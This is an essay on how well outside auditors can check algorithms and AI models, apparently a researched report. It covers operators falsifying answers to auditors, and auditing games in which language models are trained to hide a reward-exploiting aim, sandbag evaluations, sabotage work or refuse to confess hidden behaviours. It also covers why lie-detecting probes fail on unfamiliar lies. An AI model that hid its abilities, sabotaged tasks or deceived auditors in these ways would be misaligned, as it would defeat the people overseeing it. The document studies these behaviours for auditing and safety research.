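(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for one of the two models. Here ε is the share of test queries that trigger the failure, δ is the share of real requests that do, m is the number of queries, and L is how much worse the model does on triggering requests. In this example, the average error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

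An auditor who thinks of snow can test for it. But Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could build a system that misbehaves only when given a secret signal that no tester with realistic computing power could find. This worst-case theorem doesn't show that any real product works this way.

Srivastava proposes white-box access as a remedy and calculates how many samples an auditor would need with a tool that detects the dangerous state inside the model. The comparison with black-box testing is a little unfair, because the white-box auditor may also use samples of real requests. With those samples, a black-box auditor could often count the failures directly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing what users ask, which an auditor would find in the company's usage logs.

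### Operators that answer auditors differently

Meta keeps a public library of the ads on its platforms, which regulators can search for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the case as an example of an operator cleaning up only what the auditor will see.

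They also calculate how many answers an operator would have to falsify to hide a gap between two groups. In an audit of 400 people, split equally between the groups, two false answers can hide one percentage point of the gap. In the audit of 1,540 applicants described above, an operator with a true gap of 10 points and a limit of 5 would need to falsify only 39 answers to appear to meet the limit. The margin of error does not protect against false answers, since it covers only chance.

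The operator's answers can also mislead auditors without any bad intent. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a study of political polarization in 2020, so the researchers were no longer studying the system they had started with.

Even if every answer is honest, the company can change its model after the audit. The auditor can repeat old queries to see if the answers have changed, but it can't detect changes for applicants it never asked about. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay accurate under any new model that agrees with all the recorded answers. Ordinary random sampling can fail this test badly. In one of their examples, the company can still shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points even after the auditor has checked half of a group.

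Choosing queries more selectively helps only with some models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, no strategy does better than random sampling. The gap between groups can range from −100 to +100 points. After an audit of 10% of each group, models that fit the recorded answers can still have gaps spanning 180 of those 200 points. In experiments on larger datasets, simple models left the company much less room to change the gap than flexible ones did. This is a reason to use simple models in lending, whether or not people can understand them.

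Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate that after an audit of B people, a company can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. Here N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group. If each group has 10,000 applicants and the model approves half of each, N is 10,000: the 5,000 people approved in one group and the 5,000 rejected in the other. Even a perfectly chosen audit of 1,540 people would then let the gap grow from zero to about 85 percentage points.

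No lender would want that model, because it would approve nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other, regardless of who repays. The theorem assumes that the company will accept any loss of accuracy. When the researchers restricted the company to ordinary types of model, the gap grew less than the formula allows, but larger audits still didn't remove the problem. The theorems also cover only a single audit, and a second one with new random queries would expose a change this large almost immediately.

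### Catching altered answers

An auditor can look for false answers by comparing the system's answers with independent knowledge of what they should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this fails if the operator knows what the auditor will compare the answers with, because the operator can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. A private set of cases with known outcomes works better. But in simulated audits using census data and photographs, operators could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Larger audits eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four settings shown, where the task was to tell whether a person in a photo was smiling. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a false answer would probably be harder to recognize.

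Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead mix in check queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the public product. If the operator falsifies m of n answers and can't recognize the k check queries, the auditor's chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With 20 check queries, the auditor would have about a 40% chance of catching the operator that gave the 39 false answers.

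To improve those odds, they propose making the operator answer a much longer list of queries and using cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads, so that a cheating operator has to falsify answers throughout the list. In their tests, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped little when one group was very small, because a few false answers were still enough to hide the gap.

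Operators may also influence what the auditor measures. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers platforms that can improve their score on a published safety metric by replacing harmful content with an equivalent version that the metric rates less severely. It proposes giving all equivalent versions the worst score among them. Platforms can still lobby over the rules of the audit.

### A false reason for a single decision

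A nightclub bouncer could turn people away because of their skin color but tell each of them that the reason was something else, such as their shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a remote service can always hide its reasons in the same way. If the loan system refuses a 62-year-old because of age, the operator can choose a rule that ignores age but also refuses this applicant, and present that rule as the reason. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore age would refuse this applicant. The applicant can check that the stated facts are true and fit the refusal, but not that the same rule applies to anyone else.

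An auditor can expose the lie by comparing several answers. If two applicants differ only in age and get different decisions, the system must be using age. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists whenever a system uses a forbidden factor, and only then. In the worst case, though, an auditor might have to try every possible applicant to find it.

The researchers tested how hard the search would be using data on 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks, then replaced each test customer's values for four sensitive factors with those of other customers. The factors were employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined factor for sex and personal status. Changing all four at once reversed 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and personal status reversed 0.27%. They report that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to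 be 99% confident of finding a reversal. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 110 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. A regulator could easily test that many pairs, but a single refused applicant would have no realistic way to do so.

Comparing pairs of people who differ only in a protected trait can't reveal indirect discrimination. A lender that ignored age but penalized people for holding a very old bank account would pass this test, although the demographic parity gap might reveal the effect.

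A company can also give everyone the same false explanation. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced that term for explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such an explanation can also fit decisions about people beyond those it was built to cover. Collecting more explanations may therefore not expose the deception. Honest explanations may also be inaccurate, but that is a separate problem.

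### When answers are enough

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish audits that try to detect a violation from audits that certify there is none. Black-box access is much better suited to detection. If an auditor finds a large gap or a dangerous answer, the finding usually stands even if the operator cheated, because an operator would cheat to hide problems.

Outsiders can therefore use statistics to answer questions about averages and fairly common errors, provided that they know roughly what real users ask and the operator can't tell which queries are theirs. Bans on scripted queries and fictitious accounts are more harmful than they may appear because they push auditors toward official channels, where the operator knows who is asking.

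To certify that the gap is below 5 points, or that a safeguard works, an auditor also needs a guarantee that the tested system is the one customers use and will continue to use. A bank regulator can get some assurance by comparing the audit's answers with recorded decisions about real applicants and by returning unannounced. Cryptography may eventually provide stronger proof that the same model produced the answers and the decisions. These checks don't change the 3/n bound, so for failures too rare to sample, the auditor also needs usage records that show which requests to test, and either output probabilities or access to the model's internals.

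## Experiments that vary how much the auditor can see

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and they gave five main reasons. An AI system can receive so many inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can therefore miss backdoors and ways around safeguards. An auditor who sees only finished answers can't study a system's parts separately, for example to learn whether a chatbot's refusals come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers. Explanations based only on answers are often misleading. Finally, the answers offer little help in fixing a fault.

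With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the model hardest toward a failure, instead of trying changes one by one. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues add that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure won't happen, and give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Many conversations without pandering would show only that the auditor had not triggered it. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

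The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five of these points in a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *Black box auditing is fine*. She wrote that she uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. In her view, auditors should decide whether something is going wrong, such as a health-care algorithm treating Black patients badly, and engineers should find and repair the faulty part. She argued that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to look for fixable problems. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

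This disagreement is partly about words. O'Neil gets her historical data from companies that cooperate or regulators that can insist on it. Casper and colleagues would probably count such records as outside-the-box access, which most outsiders don't have. But O'Neil and Casper's group also disagree about whether an auditor needs to look inside the model, and researchers have since tested that in experiments.

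### Access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares the value of access with that of data and computing power, which an auditor may also lack. The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

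They tested every combination of the three 64 times and looked for combinations that worked equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could accept extra queries in place of more access.

They applied this method to three tasks:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap of an unfamiliar model from 4 to 100 queries. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a wide gap and penalizing others for one. They measured the average error of the estimates.
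- **Detecting a falsified answer.** Here an operator receives a query about one person but returns the model's output for a similar person who gets the opposite decision. The probe had to recognize such answers from a set of 1,500 small classifiers.
- **Detecting a lie.** Four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true. Their instructions told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe had to pick out the lies without seeing the instructions.

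For falsified answers and lies, the measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
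| Falsified answer | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lie | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so access beyond those outputs matters little for measuring it. The value of a large probe may partly reflect the method used, since an auditor who subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's needs hardly any computing power.

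Probes given only yes-or-no decisions could not detect falsified answers, however many queries they used, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Access to the raw score helped, as did access to the hidden layer nearest the input, which probably keeps information about the applicant that later layers lose. But the experiment assumed that the operator would hand over the other applicant's real internal values. A dishonest operator might invent those too, though inventing several consistent layers is harder than changing a no to a yes. Check queries can also catch falsification without access to internal values.

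Access to one hidden layer helped probes detect lies more than a large increase in data did. Probes with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, while probes with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. Probes with both one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. A company might therefore provide most of the benefit of full access by sharing the activations of a single layer. But the benefit varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so full access had much more room to improve the score on Mistral's model.

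The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, and the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. Extra data usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, and extra access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for real audits, because an auditor can't know in advance what kinds of lie a model will tell.

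Experiments with medical data also suggest that simple prediction models need little inspection. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke. They then made 24 flawed copies. A flawed copy might, for example, underestimate the risk for one group of patients or count a known danger sign as lowering the risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times by submitting invented patient records and reading the predicted risks.

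The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a run typically took 16 minutes. For two neural networks, the researchers also gave it the weights, which hardly improved its description of what the networks computed. The description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when the auditor had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many minor or nonexistent problems. Of the reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems for the sound models than for the flawed ones. A simple script the researchers wrote for these types of flaw found all 24. The prompt also listed the three types of problem to report, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do without that hint.

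### Games with a hidden flaw

Large language models can do far more than a stroke model, and some may behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret flaw and another team tries to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal the aim of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. Three of four teams discovered this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only API access, so it could query the model but not inspect it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one team's failure is weak evidence, since that team might have been less skilled or less lucky.

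People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the aim. However, Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it had used to develop them.

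Another game was about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could question the models and study their activations but not retrain them. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. A detector that read the activations had correctly flagged a sandbagger, but harmless quirks also set it off, and the auditors couldn't tell when to trust it.

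The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on one correct worked answer brought out the full abilities of both sandbaggers and exposed the one the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors finished with two correct verdicts out of five, which is worse than guessing.

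Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly without examining their weights or activations.

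The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

That audit required no access to the models' internals, but it did require knowledge of how people used the models. The saboteurs rarely misbehaved on tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues say that these models should be hard to tell apart from harmless ones without data from the relevant kind of work. Unlike a company employee, an outsider with an API account may not know what that work looks like.

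### Better questions against deeper access

Each of these games used a few models at most, so a result could depend on one unusual model or one talented auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues instead made 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

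With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best sets of tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without examining the model's internals. They used a second AI to write many different openings for the model to continue, such as the start of its own answer or of a user's next message. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

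Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. A tool meant to make models more honest by altering their activations did particularly badly, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

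Even good evidence didn't always help the auditing agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool revealed internal features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking with models they had trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Making a model continue a sentence that began with a confession was the most effective technique overall. Tools that read a model's internals also helped, but less.

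These results support O'Neil less than they seem to. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their black-box techniques include options that a standard API doesn't offer, such as having the model complete a user's half-written message. An auditor with an ordinary chatbot account might not be able to use the best tools in either study. The auditors in both comparisons also couldn't retrain the model or search its training data, the kinds of access that helped most in the sandbagging game and in the agents' replay of the hidden-aim game. The comparisons therefore show that well-designed questions can beat today's tools for reading activations, but not that questions beat deeper access in general.

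### What planted flaws can and cannot show

The researchers in these experiments know the right answer, so they can count the flaws that an auditor misses and the harmless models it accuses. Nobody can do this with confidence after auditing a commercial model.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined why training matters in *How to train your model organism*. They took 80 released models that followed a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car, and trained new models to follow the same rules by a gentler method. The released models had lost some general abilities. One of the tools that read activations tended to uncover more in the models whose abilities recovered most with retraining. Such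 a tool may therefore do poorly only because crude training damaged the test model.

How much white-box tools help also depends on the type of flaw. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. All three of their tools helped uncover the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find.

No experiment can show which of these models most resembles a commercial one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to defeat the auditors, so the flaws in those models may be harder to find than accidental ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with naturally occurring ones.

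Many of the designs also made the auditor's job easier by guaranteeing there was something to find. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often its agent would wrongly flag a sound model. False alarms were common where researchers did include harmless models. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of sound stroke models.

The auditors in these games also faced no commercial pressure. Nobody limited their questions to a list agreed in advance, threatened to sue over an accusation or decided whether to hire them again. In most of the language-model games described here, at least one author worked for Anthropic, which sells the kind of model under study. The results may still be right, and several are unflattering to the company's own methods. But independent groups should repeat the comparisons between black-box and white-box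 tools, because AI companies have an interest in the outcome.

Researchers have also done little to measure the value of outside-the-box access other than training data. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documents and deployment logs, but they did not try it.

### Which audits need more than answers

O'Neil is right about audits of whether a system treats some people worse than others. For these audits, a bank regulator would do better to demand more of the bank's records than to seek deeper access to the model. The regulator must still check that the records are genuine, because Goyal and colleagues' probes could not detect a falsified answer from decisions alone.

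Historical records can't help with a model nobody has used yet or a failure that hasn't happened. O'Neil's indifference to how a system reasons is also risky if the system may behave differently when tested. A sandbagging model passes a test of dangerous abilities by hiding them, and passing more such tests would not make it safer. Casper and colleagues are right that an auditor looking for concealed abilities or aims needs more than the model's answers. The most useful additions so far seem to be permission to retrain the model, a way to search its training data, and knowledge of how people will use it.

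The experiments give less support to their hope that a model's internals can show that a failure won't happen. In their pandering chatbot example, the auditor would rely on a classifier's failure to find the user's politics in the activations. But the lie detectors missed many unfamiliar lies despite near-perfect scores on familiar ones, so a classifier may find nothing because its training didn't cover the right cases. For now, a worrying signal inside a model is a good reason to investigate further, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

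## What outside audits and disclosure surveys have found

Auditors of real products, unlike those in the experiments, must work with whatever access they can get. Differences in access largely explain the outcomes of three influential audits from before 2020. The audit that relied on court records ended in a lasting dispute, the one that relied on queries found a problem but not its cause, and the one that relied on a hospital's data found both the cause and a fix.

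### COMPAS and the court records

In 2016, journalists at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica audited COMPAS, the program whose scores a Wisconsin judge had cited when sentencing Eric Loomis. They used Florida's strong open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County rated in 2013 and 2014, rather than querying the program themselves. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. About 4% of the matches they checked were wrong.

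The main comparison covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with at least two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. COMPAS had wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants, and had more often wrongly marked white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, analyzed the same data and, in *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued, using the kind of comparison in the third row, that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

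Both sides had their numbers right, and they disagreed about what makes a score fair. When two groups have different rates of rearrest, a score can rarely satisfy both standards. Let R be the share of a group arrested again, V the share of its medium and high scorers arrested again, and M the share of rearrested people whom the score missed. Then the share of people wrongly marked as risky is

F = R/(1 − R) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

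In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If, for white defendants as for Black defendants, 63% of those COMPAS labeled high risk had been rearrested and 28% of those rearrested had been labeled low risk, the false positive rate would still have been 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. So some of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in rearrest rates, and publishing COMPAS's formula would not have changed that. But these rates count arrests, not crimes. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, the difference in rearrest rates may itself reflect bias.

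The secrecy mattered more when people asked what caused the gap. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same later conduct. That calculation depends on how the auditor assumes the program uses each factor. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Researchers who later reconstructed part of the score also had to guess how it worked. They concluded that it did not depend on age in the simple way Northpointe had described, and that after they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the remainder didn't necessarily depend on race.

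Outsiders could not establish which facts went into the COMPAS score, though an auditor with the formula could have done so in minutes. A 2018 article reported that a much simpler model predicted about as well as COMPAS, which it described as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called that description false and said that most of the 137 inputs concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

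### Gender Shades and the face classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified each person by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They needed no records from the companies because they already knew the right answers and could check the programs' answers against them. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

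Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell why from the answers alone. They suspected the training data, because two public photo collections that researchers used to test such programs were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people. But they did not have the vendors' own training data, so this explanation was likely but unconfirmed.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company, had not been in the first audit, and they misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively. The contrast suggests that being named in the audit pushed the first three companies to act. However, the second test used the same photographs, which the companies knew about by then, so their programs may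 have improved less on other faces.

This history fits Cathy O'Neil's view that auditors should find the problem and leave the repair to engineers. The approach worked here because the fault was embarrassing, easy to demonstrate and apparently cheap to fix.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such product, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They used records from a large hospital that had the software, which included the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' later outcomes.

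Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Race was not an input, so an auditor who submitted pairs of patients differing only in race would have found no difference in their scores. Checking the algorithm against its own target would not have revealed the problem either, because it predicted that target about equally well for both groups.

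The algorithm was biased because the developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm scored them as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer then confirmed the bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it found that training the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health removed 84% of the bias.

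Queries had been enough to reveal a disparity in the face classifiers, but finding the cause of this one and a way to repair it took inside data. The researchers needed a customer's records and had to know what the model was trained to predict, but they didn't need its parameters. A bank could give an auditor similar records about its loan applicants, but it might not know if the vendor had trained the model to predict the lender's profit instead of repayment. The auditor would then have to get that fact from the vendor.

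### Recent audits of chatbots

Auditing a chatbot by queries is harder than auditing a face classifier because a question often has no single right answer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) addresses this by comparing the quality of replies to the same question asked in different kinds of English. The paper tests the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with no more access than a customer has. Rufus gave worse replies to questions in dialects such as African American English, in which a shopper might ask "this jacket machine washable?" without the verb. The audit shows that some customers get worse service, but it can't show whether the cause is the language model, Amazon's product search or some filter between them.

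Other auditors have had experts judge the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they chose the questions and compete with these assistants for audiences. The companies have since replaced the models, and only they know how often real users ask such questions or whether the new versions answer them better.

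### When a platform withdraws the data

To study what a recommender or advertising system shows people, researchers need data from many accounts, and the platform can block their access to it. A group at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political ads Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing those ads. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official ad data. Facebook said the extension collected data without authorization and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

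The privacy concern had some basis, since an extension can pick up information about people who never agreed to take part. But Facebook was deciding how much risk to accept in a study of its own conduct. In August 2024 its parent company, Meta, also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used for years to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement was open only to approved academics and nonprofit researchers, which left out most newsrooms. X had ended free research access to its data in 2023.

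Losing data in this way prevents researchers from repeating old studies as well as starting new ones. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the vendors' improvement only because they could repeat the first test. A researcher who loses access after one study can't find out whether the company fixed the fault or if it came back.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried to make employers commission audits instead of waiting for outsiders to attempt them. Since July 5, 2023, Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to make certain hiring decisions (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). The audit must be less than a year old. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

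The summary gives an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that selects women half as often as men complies once it posts the figure, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as it says so.

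For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use any automated tool, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, by an IT services firm, notes that the law doesn't cover software that stores résumés or contacts candidates without scoring them. Others may score applicants but give the score too little weight for the law to apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because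 outsiders can't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

The published audits may also overrepresent employers with good ratios. An employer with poor ratios has a strong reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, because posting the ratios would invite lawsuits.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of its work. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had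 particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Even the 17 are only potential violations. Confirming one would require records of how the employer used the score, which are not on any website. The city could learn more about employers that disclose nothing by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool. A false statement would itself be a violation, and the department would know which employers to ask for records.

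### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers tell the public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and add up the points. The indicators cover what went into the model, the model itself, and how people use it. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

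| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much secrecy grew. The researchers made several indicators stricter and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They also added four companies that scored badly: xAI and Midjourney got 14 points each, Alibaba 26 and DeepSeek 32, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The method also contributed to the rise in 2024, because companies that wrote their own reports used them to publish new information.

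Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Companies remain most secretive about their training data. They scored an average of 31% on the indicators about how they acquire data and 15% on those about the data's size, makeup and availability. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the second group. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Wan and colleagues partly blame copyright lawsuits, and expect scores to rise because of the EU's new requirement to publish a summary of training data.

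Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of its data could help people poison it, and that figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could let rivals work out its methods. Both of Google's arguments are against publication rather than against confidential inspection.

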